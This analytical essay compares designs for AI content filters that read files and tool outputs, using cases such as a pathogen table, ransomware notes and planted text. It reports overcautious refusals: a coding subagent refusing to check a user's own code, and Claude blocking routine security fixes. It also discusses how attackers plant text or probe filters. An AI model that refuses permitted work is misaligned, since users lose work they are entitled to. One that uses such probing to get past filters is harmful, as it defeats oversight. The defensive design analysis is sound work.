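In *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*, a bug report on Google's developer forum, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to send a subagent to look for bugs, edge cases and security issues in the user's own website code. The subagent stopped at once and said that its guidelines prohibited looking for vulnerabilities in "concrete targets". The main agent may have described the task in more alarming terms than the user had, or left out whose code it was. The report doesn't include the main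 agent's instructions, and the refusal could have come from the model's training, its system prompt or a filter. If the main agent had passed on the user's original message, labelled as the user's, the subagent could have read that the code belonged to the user. It might still have refused, since the user had also asked for security issues.

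## Ways to tie a flag to the request

With good labels, a filter can know that the pathogen table came from a file and that the instruction to rename came from the user. Someone still has to decide what the filter should do with that knowledge. There are three separate choices:

1. What does the filter read?
2. What does it judge? (This is the question that its score answers.)
3. What does a flag do?

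A filter could read a whole file, judge only the model's edit, and respond to a flag by hiding a few lines. Anthropic's biology filter already reads more than it is meant to judge. It reads files, but Anthropic describes its purpose as catching harmful answers and requests for restricted biology work. The renaming involves neither, so flagging it would be a mistake by Anthropic's own standard.

### Check only the user's message

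The filter receives only the typed message, so no file, web page or tool result can set it off. This option also takes the least compute, because most messages are short. It fails on the notes case because the filter never receives the ransomware request.

A filter that reads only the request can still flag harmless requests because they concern harmful topics. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a probe that looks for harmful requests in a model's internal activations before the model retrieves anything. The researchers had GPT-4o write 296 harmless requests on harmful topics, with aims such as education or fact-checking. A probe not trained on such requests flagged 91% to 100% of them. After the researchers added these requests to the training data, the probe caught at least 98.4% of the harmful requests that the models were prepared to act on, at a 5% false-positive rate.

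A simple classifier that read only the text did about as well. The requests followed fixed templates, so the improvement could be smaller on real messages, and 5% would be far too high for a product. The first result matters more here because it shows that narrowing what a filter reads doesn't tie its flags to what the user wants.

### Use a higher threshold for ingested material

The filter scores each labelled part of the context separately. It might flag a typed message at a score of 0.5 but a file only at 0.9. This adds little overhead once the labels exist. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a filter that gives a continuous risk score so that operators can adjust how strict the filter is. A provider could apply one setting to messages and another to files.

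With a higher threshold for files, the filter still acts on how alarming a file is, which is weak evidence of what the user wants done with it. If a user asked for a summary of a real chapter on making a nerve agent, the filter would block it because the chapter would score near the maximum. A politely worded request for ransomware could stay under the higher threshold, which gives a malicious user a reason to put it in a file. And a stranger could still stop someone's work by putting more alarming text where the model will read it.

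A single threshold for all the material a model reads would also be hard to set. Liu found that ProtectAI v2, an injection detector, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. Across the detectors Liu tested, the false-alarm rate on ordinary text didn't predict the rate on tool outputs. Harmful-content filters may behave differently, but a provider would have to test each kind of source to find out.

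### Screen everything cheaply, then ask a second judge

This option divides the work between two filters:

1. A cheap filter reads the whole context and the model's reply. It can't block anything and only decides whether to call the judge.
2. The judge, usually a larger model, receives the request, the suspicious material with its labels, and the answer.
3. The judge estimates whether the answer gives harmful help. Only this estimate can raise a flag.

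Let $H$ mean that the answer gives harmful help, and let $r$ be the request, $m$ the material and $a$ the answer. As before, $C_f$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_m$ the cost of a miss. The judge flags the exchange when

$$P(H \mid r, m, a) > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

For an agent, $a$ can be a proposed action instead of a written answer.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The lightweight filter has sent the judge a million exchanges because of dangerous passages in files, and the answer gives harmful help in 5,000 of them.

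| What the judge takes into account | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Probability of harmful help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a file contains a dangerous passage | 5,000 | 995,000 | 0.5% | Flag |
| The user asked for a renaming, and the answer changes one name | 1 | 200,000 | 0.0005% | Pass |
| The user asked for a summary, and the answer only mentions the nerve-agent chapter | 5 | 50,000 | 0.01% | Pass |
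| The user asked for a summary, and the answer lists the steps | 900 | 100 | 90% | Flag |

A judge given only the passage would block all one million exchanges, but one that is also given the request and the answer allows the renaming and distinguishes between the two summaries.

The result depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were a million times as bad, the threshold would be about 0.0001%, and the judge would have to flag the renaming too. Filters probably can't reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a five-in-a-million chance. For the gravest harms, then, the rule avoids flagging the programmer only if the judge can be nearly certain that the answer adds nothing. Ordinary software could help by comparing the file before and after the edit and confirming that only one name changed.

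The third choice, what a flag does, also affects the threshold. Switching to another model is less disruptive than blocking, so $C_f$ is smaller and the formula gives a lower threshold, which means more flags. A provider that softens the consequence of a flag may therefore interrupt more people.

Two-stage filters work well on ordinary traffic. In the final system Cunningham and colleagues tested, the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe sent it. This matters for a diagnostics company because the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. But the figures cover all traffic together, so they don't show how the second stage treats files.

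Reading files can also make a filter less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages. The passages were harmless and shouldn't have affected the verdicts, but 10.9% of the verdicts changed on average. In 72% of those changes, a filter missed a harmful question it had previously caught. When the filters judged a model's answer to the question, 8.4% of verdicts changed. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect, and letting the filters reason for longer or giving them a context-aware prompt helped only a little.

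The experiment doesn't cover the renaming, because the passages contained nothing dangerous. It also joined the question and the passages into one prompt, so it doesn't show how much labels from a separate, trusted record would help.

The judge also has to answer the question in its instructions. Filters that follow written instructions already exist. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that accepts a custom policy, can reason before it answers, and rates the user's input and the model's response separately. By default, it does not rate files separately.

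Models don't always follow such instructions closely. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models one written criterion at a time, covering offensive wording, harmful intent or usable methods. The models often flagged mild or quoted language when the criterion was offensive wording, and missed harmful intent and usable methods when given those criteria. On a set of real conversations with AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99% of unsafe texts with a single broad label, but only 16% with the intent criterion and 29% with the methods criterion. GPT-5.2 caught 73% with the intent criterion and 65% with the methods criterion.

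Some of these misses may be errors in the reference labels, which the researchers derived from GPT-4.1's scores. Those labels matched labels adapted from an existing dataset 70% to 86% of the time, depending on the criterion. Still, a second judge needs to distinguish intent and usable help from alarming words, and the models did worst at this.

Finally, an attacker could mislead the judge by planting false claims in the material, such as that the user has asked for a weapon or that a ransomware request is an approved exercise. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this by hiding tool results from its gate, but a judge needs to see a file to decide whether an answer completes it.

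### Judge the answer or the action

One way is to have the filter score only what the model writes or is about to do. A file can then trigger a flag only if something dangerous reaches the answer. OpenAI's second-stage check for Astra judges responses this way, and action gates do the same for tool calls. The filter has to run on every reply, which takes more compute than checking short messages but less than repeatedly reading a long context.

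A provider can still let the filter read other text as background. One prompt in *FlexGuard* includes both the user's question and the model's reply, but specifies that the question is "never assessed as risky content". A developer could write the same instruction about files, but the classifier might not follow it.

A filter that reads only the answer typically fails when the answer means little by itself. If a user asks for the missing temperature in step 4 of a nerve-agent protocol, the reply may be a single number. Code words cause the same problem. The filter also acts late, because it has nothing to judge until the model has started writing ransomware or proposed a harmful command.

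A content filter isn't necessarily good at judging actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on this task. The filter flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, it caught only 54% of injections and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. It was trained on categories such as violence and hate, which only partly match what can go wrong in an agent's tool calls.

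This option has the most relevant published evidence. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that judged only the current action was far better at distinguishing agents that obeyed a planted instruction from agents that ignored it. But nobody appears to have run the same comparison on ordinary files that happen to contain dangerous material.

### Withhold the passage and continue

The filter replaces the flagged passage with a short note before the model sees the text. The application tells the user what is missing, and the model continues the task. Sample code for Amazon's filters already does something similar by replacing a flagged tool result and letting the rest of the task proceed.

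This option works only if the filter can locate the passage that triggered the flag. If the filter gives one score for a context of 100,000 tokens, there is no way to know which part to remove. Only flagged exchanges need the extra processing, so it adds little computation.

Hiding text typically fails when the task needs that text, such as adding a new strain to the pathogen table. The renaming doesn't need the table, but it could still go wrong if the assistant rewrites the whole file instead of changing a few lines, because it might save the placeholder over the real table. To prevent this, an application would have to restore the hidden lines before saving.

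An attacker could also use the filter to hide malicious code. In the Hades packages, the malicious code comes after the comment about weapons, so withholding the comment would help a scanner. But another malware author could mix the alarming words into the code, so that the filter withholds the code the scanner needs to check. A scanner should therefore treat a withheld passage as still unchecked.

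### Fall back for one turn, then return

The provider passes the flagged request to a weaker model, as in ordinary fallback, but tries the original model again on the next turn. In the programmer's case, the weaker model would do the renaming and the original model would handle the next bug.

In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model that takes over after a flag stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Anthropic's API also tends to stay with the fallback model, through sticky routing, because the flagged text usually remains in the conversation.

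A quick return therefore makes sense only if something has changed, for example if the application has removed the table from the history or the filter has recorded that a second judge cleared it. But if clearances are recorded, a user could get a dangerous file cleared with a harmless request and then ask for something harmful. The clearance would have to lapse whenever the request changes, and the judge would have to run again.

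Without such a change, the user pays for repeated attempts and the conversation switches back and forth between models. The weaker model also has to handle whatever the first filter flagged. If the user did ask for ransomware, only the weaker model's own filters and training can stop it from complying.

### Relax the limits for verified users

A provider can check who its users are and loosen the filters for those with a legitimate need. In the formula, verification lowers the probability of harm before the judge evaluates the exchange. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" when it refines its classifiers, which is a less formal version of the same idea.

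Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the most detailed terms. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
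| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply registration details and confirm that they meet security requirements. For Defense Access, these include multi-factor authentication and replacing API keys at least every seven days, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed from December 15, 2026. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. Participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and they need separate approval before using the access for customers.

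Approval doesn't remove every block. Anthropic warns that approved users may still see refusals of permitted work. Fintable (2026) reproduces an email that Anthropic sent to an applicant in September, before the three tiers existed. In it, Anthropic said that ransomware development would stay blocked whatever the applicant's status, and offered approved users a form for reporting false positives.

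Anthropic introduced the programme with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and complaints began that month. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reported a block after asking Claude Code about new configuration options for git hooks, scripts that version-control software runs automatically.

The engineer techtipsy, whose one-line security fix Claude Code blocked in November, also objected to the programme. He complained that applicants must wait several business days, hand over an ID and lose any exemption from data retention, and may still be turned down. The programme does require ID, and two days is a long wait for a one-line fix. But his point about retention is wrong for at least some customers, because the terms online in early December let organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models keep it for internal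 use. His strongest point is that criminals can use open models that need no approval.

AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports a better outcome for one researcher, whom the filter blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It calls the block "the right call" and suggests that a public record of security work helped the researcher get approved. Seeking approval may not help a programmer who has no such record and only wants to fix their own product.

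More basically, the programme changes only the cyber filters, so a verified security team would still get a biology flag for the pathogen table. The diagnostics company would need Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions as the route to advanced capabilities for life-science researchers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* similarly requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and show a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

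Credentials also don't prove what someone intends. In September 2026, Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that Anthropic had cut off several scientists who hid their location and the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the aim was benign. These scientists had bypassed the access rules instead of going through a verification programme, but a filter could have inferred little about their intentions from their profession alone.

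### The options on the four test cases

The next table lists predictions of what each option would do, based on how it works. The first row is for comparison, and the last three options use the same broad filter but change what happens after a flag. The ideal option would let through everything except the notes and any summary that contains usable instructions.

| Option | Renaming | Summary | Notes | Planted text |
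|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag dangerous text anywhere in the context | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Check only the user's message | Passes | Passes, even if the reply gives usable steps | Passes | Passes |
| Use a higher threshold for ingested material | Uncertain | Blocks | Uncertain | Blocks if the text is alarming enough |
| Ask a second judge | Passes | Passes unless the reply gives usable steps | Blocks | Passes unless the text misleads the judge |
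| Judge only the answer or action | Passes | Passes unless the reply gives usable steps | Blocks once the model starts on the ransomware | Passes |
| Withhold the passage | Passes | Passes, without the chapter | Blocks | Passes |
| Fall back for one turn | Passes, on a weaker model | Uncertain | Uncertain | Passes, on a weaker model |
| Relax limits for verified users | Uncertain | Uncertain | Blocks | Uncertain |

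The notes case shows why a filter shouldn't rely on the user's message alone. Such a filter handles the renaming and the planted text well only because it ignores files, which is also why it lets the ransomware request through. The summary and the planted text are the strongest cases against a higher threshold, because the more alarming a file is, the more likely a filter with that threshold is to block acceptable work.

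The second judge and the filter that reads only the answer get nearly the same results in these four cases, but they differ on the missing temperature. A judge that sees the protocol can recognise that one number completes it, which a filter that reads only the number can't do. However, the judge can be misled by planted text, which the filter never reads. A provider has more reason to choose the judge if it fears skilled misuse, and the filter if it fears attacks that plant text to trigger blocking.

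Withholding looks excellent in the table, partly because none of the four tasks needs the dangerous passage. If the diagnostics company asks for a new row in its pathogen table, withholding makes the work impossible, whereas a second judge could allow it. In the notes case, withholding succeeds because the filter removes the harmful request before the model reads it, which requires the filter to recognise the request.

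Fallback leaves the mistaken flag in place, and verification makes it rarer for some people. The entries for verification are "uncertain" because the result depends on which programme the user belongs to. For example, planted text about a toxin would stop a verified security researcher as easily as anyone else. The notes entry is "blocks" because Anthropic's email ruled out ransomware development, and the current rules still prohibit extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

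There is little evidence behind the table. There appears to be no published test of a harmful-content filter on ingested material that uses the higher threshold, withholding, one-turn fallback or relaxed limits, or of a second judge that receives reliable labels. The closest is the work by She et al. with harmless Wikipedia passages. Their normal setting, in which the filter never reads the passages, is also the closest to a test of checking only the message. A direct test would give each design acceptable requests paired with dangerous files and count the blocks, then do the same with harmful requests and count the misses.

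### What a useful notice would say

The refusal response from Anthropic names a category but not the passage. In the renaming case, a more useful notice might read:

> The biology filter reacted to lines 40–95 of `assay.py`, which the assistant opened. Your message did not cause this. You can continue with those lines hidden, use another model for this edit, or report a mistake.

It identifies the passage, its source and the ways to proceed. The programmer would know that rewording the message won't help. The user with the invoices would learn which file to inspect, and a security team would learn where someone had planted text.

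A provider can find the passage that caused a flag even if its filter gives only one score for the whole context. It can rerun the filter with each labelled part left out in turn and see which omission lowers the score most. If a context has 40 parts and the filter flags 0.05% of exchanges, this adds about 2% to the number of filter runs. The method fails when several parts cause the flag together, as when someone scatters pieces of a harmful question through a codebase. The provider should then state in the notice that no single passage was responsible.

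The main objection is that details help attackers. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June 2026, when it explained why it had hidden Fable 5's safeguard against work on rival AI models. Willison (2026) reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust". In the full version, it expected that making the safeguard visible would cause more false positives until its classifiers improved. But it called hiding the safeguard the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

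A notice that names the passage reveals more than a visible flag does, but the difference may be smaller than it seems. Anyone who can see that a flag occurred can search for the cause by removing half the passages and trying again. If one passage among $N$ is responsible, this takes about $\log_2 N$ attempts, or 10 for 1,024 passages. Naming the passage saves a determined attacker those ten attempts, but it also gives honest users information that most would never search for. The search takes longer when there are several triggers, and in the Wikipedia game it took 105 calls.

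Revealing the filter's score would help an attacker much more than naming the file, because the attacker could see after each rewording whether the text was getting closer to passing. Revealing the exact words that raised the score would help in a similar way. A provider can name the file without revealing either.

It could also reveal less about text that the user typed, since those details would most help an attacker who is refining a request. For files and tool results, it might name the file to everyone, give line numbers only to verified accounts, and limit how many detailed notices an account can receive in a day. An attacker could still upload their own wording as a file and learn something from each notice. The daily limit would restrict this without affecting the programmer with the pathogen table, who would need only one notice.
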